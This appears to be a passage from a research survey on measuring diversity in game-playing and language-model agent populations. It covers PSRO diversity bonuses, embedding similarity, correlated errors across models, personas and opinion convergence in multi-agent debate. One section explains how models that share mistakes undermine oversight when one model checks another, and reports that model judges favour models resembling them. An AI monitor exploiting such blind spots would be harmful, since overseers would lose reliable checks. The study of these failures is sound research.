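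More recent work makes the case for diversity bonuses look weaker. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, compared PSRO with and without the PSD-PSRO bonus in Goofspiel with 13 cards. They used four rules for weighting the existing policies. Besides Nash equilibrium and equal weights, these were AlphaRank, based on a random walk from policies to better ones, and replicator dynamics, which shifts weight towards successful policies. The estimates of population exploitability, over four runs, were:

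| Rule for weights | After 19 million steps: no bonus, bonus | After 154 million steps: no bonus, bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| AlphaRank | 0.46, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.16 |
| Replicator dynamics | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.37, 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.23, 0.15 |

The diversity bonus made populations more exploitable early in training with all four rules. By the end of training, it clearly reduced exploitability with replicator dynamics and equal weights, but the differences with the other two rules were small compared with the variation between runs. The value of diversity therefore depends on the rest of the method and on how long training lasts.

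Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies against different mixtures. It estimates the population's exploitability with each candidate added and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate. After the same 154 million steps, its population exploitability was 0.05.

Choosing at random among the same candidates made the results much worse, so generating varied candidates wasn't enough. Rewarding candidates for diversity helped in Leduc poker but had smaller or inconsistent effects elsewhere. Diversity seems more useful for generating candidate policies than for choosing which to keep.

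The paper also proves that for any rule that calculates the weights only from payoffs within the population, there is a game with *N* strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. This can happen even if the equilibrium uses a single strategy. In one such game with 100 strategies, a rule with access to all the payoffs would need at most three additions instead of 99. Nobody has all the payoffs of a realistic game, so Global PSRO trains opponents from outside the population.

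### What a short list of opponents hides

Payoff-based measures can detect only differences that affect payoffs against the tested opponents. In Yao and colleagues' example, adding scissors to the list of opponents would distinguish basic from improved scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would think rock was useless.

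The number of opponents also limits the scores. Expected cardinality is always below the number of opponents in the payoff table, so it can't reach 2 with two opponents, even if the population contains 100 very different policies. If every match has a certain winner, three opponents allow only eight possible lists of results, so at least 13 of 100 policies must have the same list.

Policy distances can distinguish policies with the same results, and they don't require a payoff table. The second advantage matters for methods such as *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), which saves computation by not playing the population's policies against one another and so has no table for calculating response diversity. But policy distances depend on opponents too if the observations come from recorded games.

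A more direct test is to freeze the population's best mixture and train a new opponent to beat it. If the opponent succeeds, the mixture has a weakness, and the opponent can be added to the list for later tests. If it fails, the population may be strong or the training may have been poor, so it helps to train several opponents with different starting points and learning methods.

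## Can populations of language-model agents be measured in the same way?

In principle, yes. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of a complete reply *y* to a prompt *x*:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

For a language-model agent, the prompt is the observation and the reply is the action. The reply may be an answer, a message to another agent, or a *tool call*, which is an instruction to a program such as a search engine. With access to the probabilities that two models assign to possible replies, one could compare the models using the same distances as for two robots.

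In practice, companies that sell access to their models often hide the probabilities. Models also divide text differently, so "doorway" may be one token for one model and two for another, which leaves no common list of actions to compare at each step. Comparing complete replies avoids this problem, but even two replies from the same model rarely match, because a paragraph can be worded in so many ways.

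Prompts also make it harder to define an agent, because the same model can play a nurse under one prompt and an accountant under another. The role can count as part of either the observation or the agent, as with the identity numbers of robots that share a network. Counting it as part of the agent is usually more useful, but then an "agent" means a model together with its prompt, tools and sampling settings.

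### Four substitutes for policy distance

Researchers usually compare something simpler than the full distribution over replies:

| Basis of comparison | What counts as a difference | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Different chances of the next token, or of each listed option | "Yes" and "Sure" count as different actions |
| Embeddings of answers | Different positions in a space meant to represent meaning | Style and length can still increase the distance |
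| Choices in a game or task | Different moves, votes or options | A reworded reply counts as the same choice, but a reworded question may change the choice |
| Errors | Failing on different questions, or with different wrong answers | None, if answers come from a fixed list |

Suppose one agent answers a request with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, while another says "Sure" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Their total variation distance is 0.9, even though both agents agree to the request equally often. If the probabilities of replies with the same meaning were added together first, the distance would be 0.

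Even with a fixed list of options, comparing two models' choices can give the opposite impression of how different they are from comparing their probabilities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options. Their most probable options differ, but the total variation distance between them is only 0.02. Models with probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) have the same most probable option but are 0.48 apart.

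Repeated games make language models easier to compare with other agents. One can put two models in the same doorway situation many times, count how often each goes, waits or backs up, and calculate the distance from these frequencies. The prompts should vary the order of the actions, because a model that favours the first option would otherwise appear to prefer a particular action. This comparison ignores what the agents say. An agent that waits silently and one that says it will wait make the same choice, but the announcement may change what the other agent does.

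### Do similar embeddings mean similar ideas?

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, as in PopGen. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used it to compare answers to 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 answers per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

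These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

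This explains much of the apparent convergence, but not all of it. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers to show whether people's answers would vary more.

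The new study also shows how rewording can inflate embedding diversity. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the number of directions in which their answers spread out, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The most common idea did become less dominant, but the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to an idea roughly doubled, so the count of ideas isn't very reliable either.

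### Two models that fail together

If one model checks another's work, what matters most is whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. The table compares independent models with models that are either both right or both wrong on 94% of questions:

| Outcome | Independent | Same correctness on 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 87% |
| Only one right | 18% | 6% |
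| Both wrong | 1% | 7% |

The second model fails on 10% of the first model's errors if the two are independent, but on 70% of them in the other case. *Error consistency* measures how far the observed agreement in correctness exceeds what chance would produce:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.94-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.67$$

The expected agreement, 0.82, is the chance that two independent models are both right (0.9 × 0.9) plus the chance that they are both wrong (0.1 × 0.1). Without this correction, any two accurate models would seem alike just because they are usually both right.

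Goel and colleagues point out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their alternative, *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), replaces the observed agreement with the probability that the models pick the same option:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_o p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' probabilities for option *o*. CAPA then corrects for chance in much the same way. Models with identical policies can still score 0. Suppose two copies of a model give the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.82, so CAPA is 0. If the copies answer at random according to these probabilities, their errors are indeed independent.

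The average distance between answers, by contrast, is a poor measure of how often models fail together. Suppose two models that are each right 90% of the time give different answers to 10% of questions. The distance between them is 0.1 whether they both fail on the same 5% of questions, always with the same wrong answer, or on the same 10%, always with different wrong answers.

Averaging over pairs also loses information about larger groups. In this example there are four equally common kinds of question, and the table shows which of the models A, B and C fail on each:

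| Kind of question | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, as they would if the models were independent. But all three models in the first group fail together on a quarter of the questions, while the three in the second group never all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails.

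Real models also failed together more often than the correlations between pairs would suggest. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 questions is a small sample, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, no vote or other way of choosing among the 67 answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the questions.

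### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random:

| Set of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
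|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers, two independent models will choose the same one 54% of the time when both are wrong. The differences between pairs are therefore more informative than the averages. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

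Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This probably isn't mainly because good models' mistakes are on harder questions, since similarity was only slightly higher on those questions. Errors in the answer key might contribute, because good models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

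Shared errors distort evaluations in which one model grades another. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

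Job applicants could also suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But the study puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

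#### Does difference in open-ended answers predict different errors?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the distance between 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. With accuracy held fixed, distance between embeddings had a correlation of only −0.02 with shared wrong answers, so models that wrote about different things made the same mistakes almost as often as models that wrote about similar things.

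A measure based on file compression did somewhat better. A compression program can store two answers with similar structure in less space together than separately. Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of this effect due to the answers' length and the frequency of their characters. The resulting measure had a correlation of −0.15 with shared errors, or −0.22 with embedding distance also held fixed. The relationship was weaker with some other compression programs and with stronger embedding models.

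Five-model groups chosen by this measure had 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The improvement is small, but the measure doesn't require correct answers. If correct answers are available for a suitable set of questions, measuring shared errors directly is clearly better.

### Can personas turn one model into a varied population?

A *persona* is a character that the prompt tells a model to play. Paglieri and colleagues used an automated search to improve a program that writes personas, then ran the best program with three different models. Each population had 25 personas, represented as points by their questionnaire answers. The table gives the average results for ten questionnaires that the search had not used:

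| Model | Mean distance | Volume enclosed by the points | Coverage | Radius of largest empty region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.72 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.14 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.30 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 2.52 |

The Gemma population comes last by mean distance and enclosed volume but first by coverage. The Gemini population is more spread out but leaves more of the space empty, perhaps because more of its personas have extreme attitudes. Gemini might be preferable for creating a few strongly opposed characters, but Gemma or Qwen would probably be better for testing a product on every kind of customer.

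Personas can affect agents' decisions as well as their questionnaire answers. In one test, personas reacted to a food-delivery plan with a high weekly price and fixed delivery times. Personas from the best program identified 77% of the problems that any of the tested populations found, while personas that consisted only of a name identified 16%. Personas from a more elaborate prompt, written by another AI model, identified 74%, so most of the benefit came from having detailed personas rather than from the automated search.

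The evidence that personas improve accuracy is weaker. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared groups with the same persona throughout and groups with different personas, using the same pool of three models for both. These are the percentages of school mathematics problems that each group solved:

| Agents | Vote: same persona | Vote: different personas | Debate: same persona | Debate: different personas |
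|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 90.5 | 93.7 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 77.8 | 87.3 |
| 16 | 89.7 | 92.1 | 83.3 | 88.1 |

Groups with different personas did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The percentages are consistent with a test of 126 problems, where a difference of 0.8 points is a single problem. The voting results for groups with the same persona vary by several points with no clear trend, so individual gains of two to four points aren't convincing. The larger gains in debate are more promising and may mean that personas help agents keep their own views while discussing a problem.

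### What happens when the agents talk to each other?

Agents may start out different and become alike as they read one another's replies. They may also change without any contact, so a study needs to compare them with agents that work alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. Twenty-five agents with different personas discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. All the agents in a run used the same small model, one of three with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

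A separate model read each agent's text and placed its opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers measured diversity by the variance of these opinions, which is half the average squared distance between two randomly drawn agents. It was 0.573 in the first round and fell in every condition:

| Who reads whom | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reads only its own replies | 0.324 | 44% |
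| About six others, mostly close neighbours | 0.165 | 70% |
| Six or seven others, mostly in the same community | 0.097 | 82% |
| All 24 others | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended up less diverse than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 runs. Agents working alone lost 44% of their diversity, almost all of it between the first two rounds. This may be partly because only the first prompt included an instruction to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Without the comparison to agents working alone, the groups' whole loss of diversity would have looked like an effect of discussion.

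Opinions in groups became more extreme on average, while those of agents working alone became milder. The groups did not usually settle on a middle position, and in 53 runs every agent with an opinion ended up on the same side. Agents with fewer connections kept more of their diversity, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of connections from the effect of their arrangement.

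Fadel and colleagues also tried to slow the convergence. Their most successful method hid the names of speakers, merged near-identical arguments, and asked each agent for its view twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. The method updated an agent's view only if both replies moved in the same direction. It preserved more variance than ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs, but typically delayed the loss of half the variance by only about one round.

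Convergence is desirable if it leads to the right answer. *MADIAVE* (2025), which uses debate to identify product features, found that agents often agreed after one or two rounds, sometimes on the correct answer and sometimes on a wrong one. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that debate improved the quality of creative writing but made the agents' answers more alike. It attributes the similarity to identical starting prompts and to agents giving way to the majority. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) adds that agents can lose relevant facts as well as viewpoints while reaching agreement. Checking only the final answer would miss this loss.

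### Do teams of different models do better?

Using different models does reduce agreement, though often not by much. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared debate teams that used one model with teams that mixed models from three families. It converts the average agreement ρ among *N* agents into an effective number of independent agents:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

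If agents never agree more than independent ones would, ρ is 0 and the effective number is *N*. If they always agree, it is 1. For teams of 30 agents, the results were:

| Questions | One model: ρ, effective number | Three families: ρ, effective number |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Hard) | 0.89, 1.12 | 0.74, 1.34 |
| Mathematics (GSM-Hard) | 0.54, 1.79 | 0.43, 2.25 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.86, 1.15 | 0.78, 1.27 |

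Even the mixed teams counted as little more than two independent agents by this measure. But agents also agree when they are all correct, so a low effective number may not mean they share mistakes.

The case for mixed teams is strongest when researchers choose members whose errors differ. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selects teams by the quality of their members, how rarely they fail together and how much their answers differ. These teams did better than teams chosen for quality alone. Yang and colleagues report that two diverse agents can match or outperform 16 identical ones. However, one of their comparisons measures a mixture of three models against the average of the three working alone, and a mixture can beat that average without beating its best member.

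A model's family does not reliably predict its errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing one model's verdicts with those of a multi-stage system helped most, by 10.0 points, when the error consistency between the two was 0.34, and least, by 3.0 points, when it was 0.65. The study compared only six systems, but the pattern is consistent with the shared-failure example.

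A mix of models can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. By comparison, 15 independent models, each right 75% of the time, would reach about 98% by majority vote.

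*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of different models that talked to each other made poor use of their most expert member, even when the researchers told them which one it was. Chen instead tested four programs that choose a model for each question. On a mix of fairly easy questions, the best model was right 92.3% of the time and at least one of the 15 models was right 96.7% of the time, but the programs achieved almost none of the possible gain.

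The disadvantages of mixing models may be greater when agents have to act together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested teams in a survival game where some tasks require two or more agents to act at the same time or in quick succession. Mixed teams did better than same-model teams on ordinary tasks but worse on those that required coordination. One possible reason is that copies of the same model can predict one another more easily. Differences that help a team catch mistakes could then make it harder for its members to agree on who does what.
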